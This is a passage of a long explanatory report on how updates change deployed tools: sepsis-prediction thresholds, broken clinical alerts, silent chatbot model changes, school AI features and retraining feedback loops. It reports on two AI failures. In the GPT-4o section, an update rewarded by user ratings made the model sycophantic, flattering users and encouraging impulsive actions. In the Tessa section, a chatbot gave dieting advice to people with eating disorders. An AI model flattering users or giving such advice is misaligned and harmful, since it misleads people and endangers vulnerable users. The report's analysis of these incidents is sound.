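That test is the February 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, who ran the old model silently alongside the new one. It covered 227,091 encounters with adults who came to an emergency department or stayed in hospital, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. The researchers excluded scores from after a patient met that definition and set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases.

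The table gives their results for the new version. The last column is a calculation from the other figures.

| Health system | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Patients flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan (one academic hospital) | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | about 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University (one academic hospital) | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | about 150 |
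| Emory, Atlanta (six academic and community hospitals) | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | about 80 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland (one safety-net hospital) | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | about 50 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. Its lowest AUROC, 0.82 at Michigan, was close to the old version's best of 0.84. At 60% sensitivity, its PPV was about twice the old version's.

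The new model also depends less on doctors having already acted. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In an earlier study at Michigan, the first version did no better than chance in a similar test. At Mass General Brigham, the new model's AUROC did not drop when the team discarded scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they discarded those from after the first lactate order. The model may therefore still be picking up some signs that a clinician is worried.

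Wong and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the side-by-side design, which is that only the new model's alerts reached clinicians. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet Sepsis-3, which requires both, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction. The old model ran silently, so its alerts could not have this effect. But sepsis rates at the four sites stayed at their historical levels after the switch, so this probably explains little of the difference between the models.

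The 60% sensitivity also slightly overstates the model's performance. Epic advises customers to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count has come back, because early scores vary too much. The study therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Many of these patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that no alert was needed. But hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and process blood, and one with few laboratory staff at night could see a larger drop than Michigan's.

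### Copying another hospital's threshold

A small hospital may have too few septic patients to choose its own threshold, but copying a larger hospital's threshold is risky. The table shows that Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37.

The scores are not percentages, so a score of 37 does not mean a 37% risk of sepsis. Fine-tuning also gives each site a slightly different formula, so the same patient could get different scores in Ann Arbor and Atlanta. The patients differ too. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where more patients developed sepsis later in a complicated stay.

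Suppose Michigan had raised its alert threshold from 14 to Emory's 37. Of every 1,000 patients, 41 have sepsis, and the threshold of 14 catches about 25 of them. A higher threshold can't catch any additional cases, so some of those 25 would have gone unflagged. But the nurses would have had far fewer alerts, and a larger share of them would probably have been right, so the update would have looked like a great success to the ward.

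If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more than 60% of its cases but flagged more than 80 patients per 1,000, perhaps many more. Nurses would have complained within days. People report the extra alerts when a threshold is too low but mostly say nothing when it is too high, so a hospital that has to guess should worry more about guessing high.

Epic's suggested threshold doesn't solve the problem. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for first evaluating the new model. That threshold would have caught more than 60% of cases at the other three systems in the table, but a smaller share at Michigan.

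Keeping the threshold from the previous version could be even worse. Michigan had used a threshold of 6 with the first model. When Mass General Brigham tried 9 with the new one, it flagged 21% of all encounters, even though two-thirds of these were emergency visits by people who then went home. A threshold of 6 would have flagged even more. The threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms also depended on which patients the team included. It was 9 across all encounters but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

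### What the alerts are like on a ward

All of the PPVs above count each patient once, at the first alert. But a nurse responds to individual alerts and wants to know each time whether the patient is about to become septic. Measured per alert, the new model looks much weaker. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

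Tuttle and colleagues made this comparison at three hospitals near Boston that ran Epic's new model silently, without fine-tuning, in the late summer and autumn of 2024. Counting each of 31,951 hospitalizations once, they found an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 14.5%, or six false alarms for each correct one. They then went through the stays hour by hour, took each patient's highest score from the past two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

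Part of that drop comes from the method. Most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours of admission, so a model can do well simply by giving higher scores early in a stay. Comparing patients hour by hour removes that advantage. Mass General Brigham's fine-tuned model scored 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon when its team pooled the predictions, although the two hospital groups also differ in other ways.

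A common way to reduce alerts is to mute them for a few hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute substantially cut the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight-hour muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct. That figure may overstate the harm, since a nurse who checked a patient after the first alert may keep watching while later alerts are muted. Even so, the muting setting can undo much of an update's benefit, and the vendor's accuracy figures are unlikely to reflect it.

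### The cost of keeping the old version

Epic's counts show that the move from the first version to the second has been slow. In May 2025, 125 organizations were using the first version and 78 the second. By August, 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second, but more than 100 were still using the first.

For a hospital with 33 septic patients in every 1,000, catching 60% of them means finding 20. Staff using the old version would have to check 143 to 286 flagged patients to find those 20, based on the PPVs of 7% to 14% that Wong and colleagues measured. With the new version, they would have to check 77 to 154. A hospital that stays on the old model therefore uses more of its nurses' time, or misses more cases if it raises the threshold to limit the workload. An organization that refuses every update because it can't test them also takes a risk, and in this case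 it would have made the wrong choice.

Lack of data for fine-tuning is also a weak reason to wait. All four health systems in the validation had fine-tuned the model, so Wong and colleagues could not judge how it performs without fine-tuning. The hospitals near Boston used it without fine-tuning, and their AUROC of 0.86 falls in the middle of the fine-tuned range. They did not run the old version alongside it, so the size of their improvement is unknown.

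A better reason to hesitate is that neither study measured whether fewer patients died. Another is that the four systems that showed the improvement were all large organizations with researchers who could extract the scores, define sepsis and set a threshold from thousands of cases. None of them resembles an independent hospital that installs the model and leaves the threshold where it was. The model did best at the two systems that were not purely academic referral centers, which is encouraging because small hospitals also tend to have less complicated patients. The evidence also covers just one product. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* notes that several of Epic's other models have second versions too, but found only one published outside validation of any second version.

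### Checking the vendor's figures

Outside results for the second sepsis model roughly match Epic's own. Epic told Wong and colleagues that the model's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and they found 0.82 to 0.92. That agreement depends on everyone using Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis the model was trained to predict.

The Mass General Brigham team tested how much the definition of sepsis matters by checking one set of scores against three definitions. Besides Sepsis-3, they used SEP-1, which American hospitals use for federal quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis rates.

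| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Comparisons of a model before and after an update need to use the same definition of sepsis. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, partly because it counts fewer than half as many patients as septic. A quality manager probably already has a list of SEP-1 cases, since the hospital reports on them. If the manager tests a new version against that list and compares the result with an older Sepsis-3 figure, the AUROC could appear to rise by 0.05 even though the model hasn't changed.

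*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a model used in two emergency departments of a large pediatric health system was less accurate than its vendor had reported. The researchers measured accuracy at the threshold the hospitals used and took the timing of alerts into account. Yet care got slightly faster after the alerts began. The average time to a first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result, and children received their first dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of septic children, which could easily be chance. This was a before-and-after study, and the alert came with a new routine in which staff gathered to discuss the child, so the routine may explain much of the improvement.

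### When an upgrade breaks an alert by accident

When a vendor releases a new sepsis model, customers at least know that the model has changed. Hospitals also rely on hundreds of simpler if-then alerts, which someone can break by accident when changing a different part of the software.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four such malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The researchers estimated the number of missed or extra alerts by comparing each alert's count with its normal pattern. One patient can set off the same alert many times, so the number of patients affected was much smaller than the number of alerts.

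| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How people noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | 9,774 missed alerts | By chance, during a demonstration | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added blank conditions on sex and smoking, apparently by mistake | 176,708 missed alerts | Researchers graphed the counts of all 201 alerts | 850 days |
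| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade tidied up some program code | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained at once | A few days |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | After a server restart, a drug-classification service stopped recognizing these drugs | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained | 19 days |

The upgrade caused the most obvious failure, which was also one of the least dangerous because it was so easy to notice. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears. The hospital had considered the upgrade low-risk, and the change that caused these errors was not supposed to affect the reminders.

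The amiodarone alert's failure was much harder to notice. The alert applied only to people who had taken the drug for at least a year, so the new code had no visible effect for the first 12 months. After that, the alert still worked for patients whose records held the old code. As those patients stopped taking the drug and new ones replaced them, the number of alerts fell too slowly for any single day to look wrong. The lead alert stopped altogether, but the log where staff were supposed to record every edit had no entry about it, and the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had changed.

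Brigham had built its own record system, so its problems might have been unusual. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) therefore examined how often 226 alerts fired over five years in the Epic system at Oregon Health & Science University, which later took part in the sepsis validation. The researchers confirmed four malfunctions and could not explain nine other odd patterns. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four. One alert, meant to make sure patients got a flu vaccine before going home, did not fire for two whole winters because nobody had switched it back on. The researchers estimated that a site with more than 200 alerts should expect one or two malfunctions a year. All four malfunctions came from local maintenance, so neither switching to a commercial vendor nor refusing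 its upgrades would remove the problem.

Software upgrades can make alerts fail. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, describes 68 malfunctions at 14 American sites that used several brands of record software. Ten came from defects in the software, which almost always appeared during upgrades, and another ten came from new codes that a rule did not recognize. Users reported 37 of the 68, while testing found only five. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. The true proportion of missing alerts is probably higher, since people can only contribute the cases they know about. At one hospital, an outside service that checked orders for scans returned no results for four days, so no alerts appeared. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out because an automatic monitor showed that alerts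 had dropped from over 1,000 a day to zero.

These were mostly fixed rules, and a predictive model might be harder to monitor. A rule that loses its only drug code stops producing alerts, and the drop is clear on a graph. A model that loses one of its 66 inputs still produces a score for every patient, and the alert count may barely change. The lost heart failure code described earlier would have this effect. No study here measures how often upgrades damage predictive models this way, so the figures for rules are only a rough guide.

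Later work suggests that hospitals have not solved the problem. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, all involving the codes for how a patient takes a drug, with both false and missing alerts. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) were still working out a systematic way to find faulty alerts at a tertiary health system. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most of the interviewees, who work with medical AI, described their institutions' monitoring as ad hoc. A medical informatics chief at a major academic center recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model once a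 year. With annual checks, an alert could stay broken for up to 12 months.

Even when staff notice a fault, they may have trouble convincing anyone that an upgrade caused it. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a hospital system whose drug pumps normally received their settings from the electronic record. Staff reported that the flow rate had stopped filling in and asked whether recent upgrades to the record and pharmacy software were to blame. The idea was dismissed until someone checked the pumps' data, which showed 80 to 90 failures in the previous two months and more than 900 in the first two weeks of the current month. The upgrades were the cause, and a fix followed quickly.

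## How chatbot updates reach charities and schools

A hospital can find a broken alert by counting alerts, but a chatbot that has begun to give bad advice answers just as many questions as before, so somebody has to read the answers. If they look wrong, it can be hard to find out what changed or who changed it.

Many of the chatbots that schools and charities use have three layers. The first is a general-purpose language model from a large company such as OpenAI or Google. The vendor adds the second layer, which includes a system prompt, written instructions that go to the model with each user's message. An essay tool's prompt might include instructions to comment on structure first and never to rewrite a student's sentences. The vendor may also add filters that block certain questions or answers. The third layer is the settings that the customer controls, such as which year groups can open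 the chatbot.

Any of these layers can change while the product keeps its name. The model's maker may release a version that follows the vendor's instructions less closely, or the vendor may reword those instructions to suit a different customer. A new feature may be on by default. If a school complains that the chatbot's comments on essays have got worse, the vendor can truthfully reply that it changed nothing if the model's maker made the change.

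### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. University researchers designed it with NEDA's funding, and a company then named X2AI, now Cass, ran the software. Tessa delivered Body Positive, a course of eight conversations about body image for women at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers wrote Tessa's side of the conversations in advance, and the chatbot had no general language model. The company's software did use an algorithm to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative.

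*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven reviewers read transcripts from this version of Tessa every month from December 2019 to May 2020, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. They found that even fixed replies could do harm. When one user wrote of having no friends and hating their own appearance, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team rewrote replies like this one and found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines. The reading took at most 60 hours. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that in a separate small study, worries about weight and shape fell more among students who used Tessa than in a control group, at both three and six months.

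NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 and paid Cass nothing to run it. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that later in 2022 Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, described this as part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature." Chan and colleagues mention that the original Tessa already relied on the company's general platform to recognize and respond to questions. Cass may therefore have upgraded a shared component and changed Tessa along with every other chatbot that used it.

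In March 2023 NEDA told its staff and volunteers that it was closing its telephone and online helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, and moving toward the chatbot Tessa. After the news became public in late May, people went to the website to try it. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose weight by limiting calories. The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) reports that it also recommended tracking her measurements, perhaps with skin-fold calipers. When she replied that she had used calipers during her eating disorder, it suggested where to buy some. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder, and it still recommended a calorie deficit.

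NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's report, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. NEDA and Cass then gave accounts that conflict on several points.

| Question | NEDA | Cass |
|---|---|---|
| Had NEDA agreed to generative AI? | No. Cass never told NEDA about the change, and NEDA would have refused it | The change was part of the contract |
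| Had the new feature given bad answers before May 2023? | The chief executive did not know of the case Cass described | Yes. NEDA reported one earlier in 2023, and Cass dealt with it right away |
| What went wrong in May? | At first, NEDA blamed "bad actors" trying to trick Tessa | The feature broke its guidelines 0.1% of the time |

Only the contract could settle the first question, and both sides may be right, because a contract can let a vendor upgrade its platform without requiring it to announce each upgrade. But NEDA plainly did not know what software it was offering. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* (2023), NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, quotes Rauws as still trying to determine how "a closed system" had produced the advice. Several days after the shutdown, she was still waiting for an explanation.

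The 0.1% figure comes from about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend. That total seems to include users' messages and Tessa's scripted replies, so the share of generated answers that were harmful was probably higher. Thompson also told VentureBeat that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that NEDA "hadn't seen anything like that". But in October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity had sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa telling her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws says this advice was scripted, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, says her team didn't write it. If both are right, someone outside her team had already added to the script by then.

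A lack of complaints was weak evidence because a person with an eating disorder may welcome dieting tips. Reading transcripts would have been a better check. At the researchers' reading pace, this would have taken roughly ten hours a month for the number of users Tessa had after its launch. NEDA had around 100 helpline volunteers who knew the subject. One of them, Faith Fischetti, tested Tessa with common helpline questions after hearing about the closure and got links unrelated to her questions.

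Closing the helpline also changed who was likely to use the chatbot. The researchers had designed Tessa for people at risk of an eating disorder and excluded anyone who already had one from their trial, so even the original script might not have suited the helpline's users.

### OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update

A company that makes language models can test them far more thoroughly than a charity can, but it can still miss a fault that users notice within days. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive actions.

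OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, the training system scores them on several signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

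OpenAI's update generally did well on automatic tests of ability and behavior, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, whose job is to talk to each new model before release, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company went with the users' ratings despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

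Users' approval had shaped the training and also served as evidence that it had worked, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well in that trial. The same could happen in a school. If a chatbot starts giving students kinder and less specific comments on their essays, a survey asking students whether they like the comments may well show an improvement.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear the update had a problem. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. Within a few days, users had three different combinations of model and system prompt, all called GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

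ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and complaints about the update arrived quickly. A tool used by 300 students would draw far fewer complaints, and its vendor might mistake them for differences in taste. It is unclear whether the update also reached tools that other companies had built on GPT-4o.

### How much answers change between versions

Researchers have compared versions of language models since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those models are long out of date. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes a newer study, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. They used the same model name both times, which OpenAI can point at a new version without telling users.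 By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

A chatbot's answers can vary even when nobody has updated it, because language models generate text partly at random. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same questions to the same versions, the answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. At 7%, a teacher who reran 50 old questions would expect three or four answers to change by chance. To detect an update, the teacher would need to see clearly more changes than that, or changes that all went in the same direction.

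An update can also make some answers worse while improving the average. Suppose an old version answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and the new one answers 170. The new version might have corrected 25 wrong answers but lost 15 right ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these losses negative flips. The researchers looked for an easy way to predict them, such as from the model's confidence or how much its answer had changed, and found none that works everywhere. A vendor therefore can't easily tell a school in advance which questions will get worse, so the school would have to test the ones it cares about.

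Some failures involve the form of an answer more than its content. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which several versions of Anthropic's Claude wrote computer code. Some versions added explanations when the instructions asked for code only, and one wrote in the wrong programming language. Such failures matter for a school's tool if the vendor's software requires a fixed format, such as a grade followed by a comment. One version also passed a test one day and failed it the next. The researchers suspected that the company had made an undisclosed change, but a single failure could equally be due to chance.

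Vendors can request a model by a dated name, which is supposed to keep them on one version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) casts some doubt on this. It reports an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a clear effect, but eight more in June each showed an effect of exactly zero. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model's name had not changed, and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That is possible, but an effect of exactly zero in all eight runs could also mean that part of the experiment had stopped working.

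### New features in products that schools already use

In August 2026 Google opened the Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom, its learning platform, to students of all ages, having previously limited it to those aged 18 and over. Google (2026) posted instructions for administrators on August 4, and the rollout began on August 10. The chatbot was on by default for students whose district had already allowed them to use the separate Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a study tool. It stayed off if the district had switched Gemini off for students. The districts where it came on had therefore made their decision about Gemini before the chatbot was part of younger students' classwork.

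Google argues that schools had time to prepare because it announced the plan in June, but much of that time fell in the summer vacation. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Michael Martin, principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, learned of the change from a news story. Google also argues that administrators can turn Gemini off whenever they like. To turn it off only for students under 18, they have to put those students in a separate group in the administrator's console. That isn't difficult, but somebody has to know it needs doing, and most small districts have three or fewer IT staff.

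In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Robbie Torney of the Youth AI Safety Institute objects that Google adds features to student accounts by default and leaves administrators to notice them. The institute had rated Gemini's school version "High Risk" in January. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, by contrast, is off for school students until an administrator turns it on, so vendors can release such a feature without making it the default.

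Google has switched on other features in a similar way. In February 2026 it began enabling Gemini inside the Docs, Sheets and Slides of education customers. Smith (2026) told staff and students at Middlebury College in Vermont that the IT department had turned it off while the college discussed what to do. Earlier, in September 2025, an update to Google's Chrome browser put a "Homework help" button in the address bar when students opened a course page, and clicking it sent Google a screenshot of the page. Lesley University's *Advisory* warned that the button was on by default and not managed by the university. D2L (2025), which makes a learning platform, later reported that Google said the button was a test, which it had paused. The learning platforms themselves hadn't changed, so a school that read every notice from its platform's vendor would not have known about the button.

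People noticed these changes because a new tab or button appeared. If a vendor replaces the model behind an existing button, teachers and students see nothing new on the screen. That may be why well-documented examples in schools are hard to find, and the lack of examples doesn't show that such replacements are rare.

### When the vendor fails

A tool can also disappear. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district unveiled Ed, a chatbot meant to answer families' questions about grades and tests in several languages. The contract with its maker, AllHere, was worth up to $6 million over five years. LA School Report says that the rollout began with 100 of the district's lowest-performing schools and that within three months AllHere's founder had left and most of its employees were on furlough. By July the district had switched Ed off, Education Week (2024) reported. The district had already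 paid $3 million. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September, and in November federal prosecutors charged the founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. She has pleaded not guilty.

The district was the second-largest in the country and had far more staff than most to examine a supplier. Testing Ed's answers would not have revealed that the company was about to collapse. A small school that depends on one chatbot also needs to know how it would manage if the service stopped in the middle of a term.

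### Limits in New York and Los Angeles

On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrollment, according to Klein (2026) in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*. Los Angeles announced a moratorium the same week. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–2023 and were reconsidering the blocks by the following August.

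The new limits came amid worries that schools rely too much on technology, and updates were not the main issue. A moratorium still protects students from a bad update to any chatbot it keeps them from using. But Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) points out that bans may be hard to enforce because AI is already inside classroom products. For example, Gemini can appear when a student runs a search on a school Chromebook, and Torney says even an administrator can't turn off the AI in Google's search engine. To enforce a ban, a district has to keep checking whether its existing products have added a chatbot.

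## How automatic retraining can make a model worse

Retraining is the standard remedy for a predictive model that has lost accuracy. A vendor that retrains a sepsis model every three months first collects the records of patients treated since the last update. It then labels each record, usually with a program that checks whether the patient met a definition of sepsis. It trains a new model on the labeled records and compares it with a reference, such as the version now in use, on a set of test cases. If the new model does well enough, the vendor releases it. In a fully automatic system, software does all of this.

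The cycle can go wrong even if the software works as intended. The labels may be misleading because the model has already influenced what doctors did and recorded. A long series of models may also pass the comparison, each slightly worse than the one before.

### When a prevented case looks like a false alarm

Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same vital signs and lab results, and 40 of them will develop sepsis unless someone treats them early. The model gives each of them a 40% risk, which is above the alert threshold of 30%. Doctors start antibiotics early, and 20 of the 40 never develop the organ failure that the definition of sepsis requires. The records now show 20 cases of sepsis and 80 false alarms, so the retrained model gives such patients a 20% risk. Similar patients who arrive later don't set off an alert, doctors treat them later, and the sepsis rate returns to 40%. Real alerts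 prevent far fewer cases, but they change the training labels in the same way.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem for any risk score that replaces one already guiding treatment. The new score predicts what happens to patients who receive the care that the old score prompted, and that care may stop once the old score is no longer used.

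Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the effect with intensive care records in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). They trained a model to predict deaths in one period and pretended to use it in the next, changing the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients it had correctly flagged. They then retrained the model on the altered records. When only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, a single retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, raising false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors.

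The drop in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 was one of the worst results. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, a summary of the published version, gives a range of 9% to 39% for the specificity lost after one retraining, and this drop is at the top of that range. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as safe died because staff paid them less attention. If a tenth of all patients died, these added deaths would have changed about four labels per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the prevented deaths did. The successful alerts may therefore explain only part of the loss.

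Evidence from a model in real use suggests a smaller effect. Since 2020, CHARTwatch has been predicting which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers used these findings to choose realistic settings for a simulation, and estimated that each retraining would lower the AUROC by less than 2%, though the losses would add up over repeated retrainings.

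A vendor can't solve this by tracking only its own alerts, because other tools change the records too. Vaid and colleagues also simulated a hospital that used a model for kidney injury and later trained another to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alerts worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

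One remedy is to retrain without the patients whom an alert may have helped. Colacci and colleagues found that dropping patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may reduce the damage. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, dropping patients whose doctors had acted on an alert did not fully restore specificity. That method also requires a record of which alerts doctors acted on. Without one, the vendor may have to drop every patient the model flagged, including most of the very sick patients the model needs to learn from.

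### When a false alarm looks like a real case

A model's mistakes can also end up in the labels. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. If doctors believe the prediction and switch the patient to palliative care, the patient may die, and the prediction will be recorded as correct. A model retrained on such records learns to repeat its own mistakes, which the paper calls error amplification.

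A false sepsis alert could have a milder version of this effect, because the cultures and antibiotics it prompts count toward the Sepsis-3 definition. A patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason may then meet the definition without having sepsis.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 80 of them along with 90 patients who don't have it. Its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value (PPV) is 47%. If half of the 90 false alarms are recorded as sepsis, the records show 145 cases, of which the model flagged 125. Its sensitivity now appears to be 86% and its PPV 74%. A hospital that checked the model against its own records would see a clear improvement, although the model is the same and nearly a third of the recorded cases are wrong.

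Adam and colleagues tested a worst case in which every false alarm was recorded as a death. Using about 31,000 intensive care records, they trained models to predict death within 48 hours and updated them every year on later patients. The models deteriorated more slowly when the alert threshold wrongly flagged 9% of survivors instead of 19%. When false alarms were common, simple models also deteriorated less than complicated ones, which can memorize wrong labels. Real hospitals should do better than this because doctors overrule some alerts, as the clinicians using CHARTwatch did.

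In a test on income data, frequent updates did more harm when each update discarded the oldest records, because wrong labels then made up a growing share of the training data. They did no extra harm when the training set kept all the earlier records.

Wrong labels of this kind are hard to find afterwards. On one dataset, none of the three methods Adam and colleagues tried for spotting them did better than chance. Leaving out every patient the model had flagged worked best on the hospital data. A silent trial can't reveal the problem in advance, because a prediction no clinician sees can't influence the record.

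A model looks worse than it is when staff prevent the cases it predicted, and better than it is when its mistakes are copied into the records. Both can happen in the same hospital, so a steady positive predictive value in its records is weak evidence that the model still works as well as before. Test cases from before the hospital started using the model avoid both problems, but they become less representative as patients and treatments change.

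### How small losses add up

Even with perfect labels, a vendor has to decide how much worse a new version may be. It can't insist on an improvement in every measure, because scores vary a little by chance. Suppose it allows sensitivity to drop by up to 0.015 compared with the previous version. A model that starts at 0.723 can fall to 0.708 after one update and to 0.573 after ten. It would then miss 150 more of every 1,000 septic patients, despite passing every test. If the vendor instead compares each new version with the original by the same rule, sensitivity can't fall below 0.708.

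Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual loss bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the last if its makers only have to show that it is not much worse. In one of their simulations, every candidate was 0.025 worse than the current version in either sensitivity or specificity and 0.0125 better in the other. The rule allowed a loss of 0.05 if the other measure improved, so each candidate was acceptable, but every two updates made both measures worse. In another simulation, the candidates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

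The table gives the average sensitivity of the final model under four rules.

| Rule for approving a candidate | Candidates get steadily worse | Candidates improve, then rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
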